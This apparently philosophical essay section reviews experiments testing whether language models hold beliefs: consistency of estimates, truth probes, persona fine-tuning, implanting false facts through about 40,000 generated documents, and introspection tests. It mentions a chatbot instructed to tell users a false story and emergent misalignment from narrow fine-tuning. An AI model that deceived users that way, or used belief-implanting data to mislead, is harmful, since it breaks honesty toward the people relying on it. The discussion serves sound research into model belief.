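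## Tests for belief in language models

Asking the ferry company's chatbot about the bridge can't reveal its beliefs, if it has any, because its instructions tell it to say that the bridge is closed. Researchers have therefore looked for less direct evidence. Some check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent. Others look inside the model for a difference between claims it treats as true and claims it treats as false, or try to talk it out of something it has said. Most of this work is about lasting belief. It is harder to test whether a model ever judges something true at a particular moment, as Ana does at the junction.

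### Predicting some answers from others

Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single number can account for a model's answers to different questions about the same case. The number, z, lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that something is so. If the model acts as though it has such a belief, an observer should be able to work out z from some of its answers and use it to predict the others.

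Suppose a chatbot thinks there is an even chance that the bridge is closed, and a traveller asks it to recommend the tunnel if the chance is at least one in three. It ought to recommend the tunnel, but models do not follow such rules perfectly, so the theory predicts only how likely the recommendation is:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold in the request, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. α is the model's general tendency to act, and β is how sharply its decision depends on whether z is above the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that z = 1/2, τ = 1/3, α = 0 and β = 3. The odds for z are 1 to 1 and the odds for τ are 1 to 2, so the difference between the logits is the logarithm of 2. Multiplying this by β gives the logarithm of 8, so the odds of recommending the tunnel are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9. With β = 1 the probability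 would be only 2/3, and with β = 0 it would be 1/2 whatever the model believed.

Smolin and Wilder use this formula to test whether their predictions carry over to new kinds of decision. In their main analysis, each decision has its own α and β, and the formula includes logit(z) but not the threshold. The model's behaviour then shows its actual threshold, which may differ from the one given in the instructions.

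One study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to say whether a patient should be screened for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the models gave three probability estimates and thirteen decisions, each in response to a separate prompt. Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average. For example, a model that assigns a probability above one third should say yes in all three of these situations: when told to act above a threshold of one third, when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, and when missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

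Smolin and Wilder then predicted the decisions from the estimates, and the estimates from the decisions. For the most capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, meaning that the prediction usually put two cases in the right order when the model had answered them differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in these models' outputs (R²). Weak models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z, but only loosely, and they often acted only at a higher degree of belief if the decision was presented as a bet, which the strongest models hardly did.

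A bet can change what people do too, and a cautious person may decline to bet on something they believe. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even the weaker models may have degrees of belief, though ones that don't translate neatly into probabilities. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Asking is a good test in these cases, but the prompts gave the models no reason to misreport, unlike the ferry company's instructions.

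This is good evidence that a strong model's answers about a case reflect a common estimate. But a medical risk calculator could also give consistent answers about kidney disease, by computing a probability from the patient's age and health and comparing it with any threshold we chose. An interpretationist can correctly reply that the calculator could not also play Werewolf, but then much of the case for belief comes from the range of things the model can do rather than the consistency of its answers within each domain.

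Each prompt also contained all the information about the case. A model might therefore give consistent answers because it assesses the same patient in the same way each time, without holding any opinion about him between prompts. So the test can't distinguish a stored belief from a reliable way of forming one, though this need not be a problem for someone who thinks that people can believe things they have never thought about.

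Repeating the same questions is a weaker test of consistency. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models two surveys about what the world is like. On one survey, which asked, for example, whether the world is good or safe, each model's answers varied little from one occasion to the next. But a 171-word prompt recommending mindfulness and compassion changed the models' answers on more than half of the positions in the other survey. A person might also answer differently after reading such a passage, but we would hesitate to say that she had changed her view of reality, because she might just be going along with the passage.

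### Estimates that form during reasoning

A model often reasons before answering, and its reasoning can differ each time. To test whether this affects the answer, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason five times about each of thirty cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

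Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict a model's decisions from estimates it gave after the same reasoning, and from estimates it gave after different reasoning about the same case. The first method generally worked better, sometimes by a wide margin, but the second still worked fairly well. So the trained model tends to reach certain estimates, but it can reach a different one in a particular conversation. This fits Chalmers's suggestion that the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, though Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled the question.

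The result suggests that something happens during the reasoning that affects what the model does next, much as Ana's judgement at the junction does. But a model trained to continue text will tend to keep the text consistent. If the reasoning includes the claim that Jamie has been avoiding questions, the model may assign a higher probability to Jamie being a werewolf, whoever wrote the reasoning. Researchers would have to compare the effects of the model's own reasoning with those of reasoning that someone had pasted in to learn whether the model had reached a conclusion or was only continuing a passage.

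### Reading truth from a model's activations

Representationalists want to know whether anything inside a language model corresponds to a belief. As the model processes a sentence, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for a set of true sentences and low for false ones, and they test the probe on sentences about other subjects. If it works there too, the model's activations contain information that separates truths from falsehoods in general.

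The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that early probes of this kind could fail on simple negated sentences. A probe that did well on "Paris is in France" might do badly on "Paris is not in France". They also argued that success would not show that a probe had found what the model believes, because true sentences tend to have many other properties in common, such as being widely accepted or likely to appear in a textbook.

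Later work answers some of this. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes that transferred better between subjects, and Sturgeon and colleagues report that Kenneth Li and others made models more truthful by altering their activations in the direction of truth. This suggests that the information the probe finds in a model affects its output. But likely sentences and true sentences still overlap a great deal. A probe for belief also should not track truth exactly. If Ana believes a prankster's sign that says an open bridge is closed, a good test of her beliefs should show that she thinks it is closed. We therefore need cases in which the model's output, or what it has learned, is false.

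### Role-played beliefs

Role-play provides such cases. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will affirm that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. To find out whether the model also comes to represent this as true, Sturgeon and colleagues studied ten historical figures and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared falsehoods the person would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics the person would have rejected.

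They produced the personas in several ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions with answers in the character's voice. Character training went further, first training the model towards a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they used "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in general.

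They set the probe's scale so that 0 was the average for false sentences and 1 the average for true ones. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The larger of their main models, Llama 3.3 70B, gave these results:

| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
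|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. In the emergent misalignment row, the shift covers falsehoods about historical atrocities, such as Holocaust denial, while the other two figures cover thirteen kinds of statement, including ordinary facts about geography. The shift for character training appears elsewhere in the paper as the difference between falsehoods the character would have believed and falsehoods he would have rejected, a different measure from the first row's.

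Still, the contrast between ordinary fine-tuning and the other two methods is large. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model sounded like Darwin nearly all the time but usually gave up his false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as Darwin. It defended 65% of the truths he would have accepted. An actor might behave the same way if an audience member questioned one of his lines and he improvised a reply in character. Prompting the model to adopt a persona likewise changed what it said much more than it changed the probe's readings.

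Character training seems to do more than this, since character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. If the assistant had undergone this training, it would be less natural to say it was only playing a part.

Defending a claim is not by itself reliable evidence of belief. The misaligned models defended false statements of every kind, even kinds for which the probe had hardly moved, and they defended truths less often than falsehoods (35% against 56% on the larger model). They may just have become more likely to stick to any false claim already in the conversation. The lying ferry operator would also stand by his story if a motorist said that experts disagreed. Whether a model goes on to use the claim is better evidence, since the ferry operator would take the bridge himself if he were in a hurry. That test is also limited, because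 the question came straight after the false claim and a model could answer it by keeping to the story.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking how likely or how coherent a statement is. They rule out that it tracks what the character would say. They trained a second probe to separate falsehoods the character would have believed from those he would have rejected, and it picked out an almost entirely unrelated pattern in the activations. But the aether is unreal and nearly all modern writers treat it as unreal, so a probe that tracked modern opinion would give the same low reading while the model was playing Darwin. Modern opinion may to some extent be what the model believes, since it learned from what people wrote, but the experiment does not show this.

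Where the sentence appears also matters. Sturgeon and colleagues presented each statement as though the user had written it and took the reading at its final word, so the model had not asserted the statement. The probe may therefore show how the model assesses a statement it reads, without showing what happens when it makes one. The researchers say that their results do not change much if the statement is in the model's own turn, but the appendix they cite for this describes a different check. Testing whether the model judges its own statements true as it writes them would require readings from those statements.

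### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can train a model to be wrong instead of asking it to play someone who is wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* One of their false facts is that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their most successful method was to generate about 40,000 documents that took the false fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and train the model on them along with ordinary web pages. They compared this with writing a persuasive prompt and with directly editing the parts of the model that store a fact.

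A person who believed that cakes bake at 450°F would not only repeat the claim but also set her oven to that temperature, and she might expect bakeries to wear out their ovens sooner. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked the models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance. The persuasive prompt and the training documents both generally led the model to use the false fact in such tasks, but direct editing mostly failed to do so.

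The researchers put the models under pressure by telling them that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having a second model argue with them for four turns. With the persuasive prompt, the models often abandoned the claim, but with the documents they usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test, longer reasoning made almost no difference either, and models rarely reversed an answer they had settled on early in their reasoning.

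The prompted model resembles the defence lawyer, who reasons from her client's innocence without believing in it. The model trained on documents is more like someone who learned the wrong temperature from every cookbook she read. The cookbook comparison works less well for wildly implausible claims. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Like Juliet, the model has only some of a believer's dispositions, and there may be no fact about whether it believes the law.

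On a standard truth probe, the false claims looked true after either the persuasive prompt or the documents, except for the most implausible ones. Yet it had been easy to argue the model out of the prompted claims. A truth probe can therefore give a high reading for a claim that the model will abandon in conversation. This suggests that the probe can detect something short of belief, if we count backing down as a sign that the model never believed the claim. A defender of the probe could say that the model did believe it and was then talked out of it, since people also give up real beliefs when someone argues against them.

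Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on a smaller model. They trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, including truths they had implanted the same way. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. The researchers warn that a falsehood could stand out without the model disbelieving it. For instance, the documents they generated used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might pick up traces of that. Similarly, a handwriting expert might be able to tell which entries in Ana's diary were copied from the newspaper, even though Ana believes all of them.

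### Whether a model can recognise its own output

The implanted facts show how firmly a model can hold a claim, but not whether it can access its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which Lindsey changed a model's internal states and checked whether its reports changed to match.

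Lindsey first recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as dust. He then added them to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed one before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order prevented the model from inferring the injection from its own output. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Its positive reports were therefore informative, but it usually missed the concept or failed to describe it. Lindsey adds that the model may have made up further details, such as how the thought felt.

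Another experiment is closer to judgement. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researcher writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually answers that it was an accident. If he adds the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepts the word as its own, and may invent a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern for another word does not have this effect, nor does adding the pattern for "bread" only after the reply.

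The model therefore seems to check the word against traces of what it was prepared to say, as well as against what would have been sensible. Wilkinson's cook, who says "salt" when she means "pepper", could notice her slip with the same kind of check. But being prepared to say "bread" doesn't require taking anything to be true. When the model writes the story about the ferry operator, it is also prepared to say "The bridge is closed". If asked whether it meant to write that line, it could correctly answer yes without having judged that the bridge was closed. The test can distinguish the model's own words from someone else's, but not the lines it asserts from those it gives to a character.

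Models do not recognise inserted text reliably either. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements of preference that went against a model's usual answers. When asked about these statements, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them in only 9–35% of cases, depending on how they were inserted, though it never disowned its own words in this test. Sometimes it returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. In more realistic settings, a model's answers depended partly on formatting, and one model disowned most of its own successful work. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the prompt for a similar test included an instruction to look for sudden changes of style. A model that succeeded that way would be examining its reply much as an outsider would.

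The ability to notice injected concepts has held up better in later work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found it in other models, at moderate rates and with no false alarms. The paper found no sign of the mechanism in models trained only to predict text, which suggests that the ability comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports an objection from Singh and others that the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. It argues in response that detecting a change in one's own internal state is introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and does not just put it directly into words.

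The reply is reasonable as a claim about what "introspection" means. But detecting something unusual would be little help to a model that had to say whether it was judging or supposing. Both can be ordinary states, so the model would have to tell ordinary states apart. Even if it could, we would need some other way of knowing when it was judging to check its reports.

### Testing a single output

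Suppose a model passes all the tests of lasting belief. It gives consistent answers about the bridge in separate conversations, it keeps to them under pressure, and a probe classifies "The bridge is closed" as true. We could then say that the model believes the bridge is closed. But it could believe this even while repeating the radio bulletin or writing the story, so these tests can't show which of its outputs are judgements.

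The branching experiment is more promising because it tests what follows from a particular point in a text. Researchers could stop a model just after "The bridge is closed" and branch from there many times, asking a different question in each branch, then repeat the same questions from just before the sentence. If the sentence makes the model more likely to recommend the tunnel and to predict queues there, it has some of the effects of a judgement. If the model was only listing a possibility, the sentence should make much less difference.

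A functionalist about judgement could observe what a model would have done by running it again from the same point. Nobody can do this with Ana, so when the lorry hits her car just after she reads the sign, we can only suppose what she would have done next.

The method would still have trouble telling supposition from belief. If the traveller says "Assume the bridge is closed and plan my route", the model will recommend the tunnel just as it would if it had concluded that the bridge was closed. Telling the two cases apart would require a continuation that includes the question "Is the bridge really closed?" The answer might show that the model had only been supposing it, but the question might also make the model consider the matter for the first time, just as Ana may change her mind about the bridge while trying to find out what she already thinks.

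A defender of the assent view would look for a sign inside the model that appears when it asserts a claim but not when it supposes or quotes one. Slocum and colleagues found a hint of something similar. One of their harder probes was using patterns connected with hypothetical scenarios, so models may represent whether a sentence describes something imagined. None of the experiments described here looked for such a sign in the model's own answers. If a sign were present when the model answered the traveller and absent when it listed the closure as a possibility, it might reflect only the wording of the answer, which is probably more confident. The comparison would also have to include a story in which the ferry operator is just as sure as the assistant that the bridge is closed.
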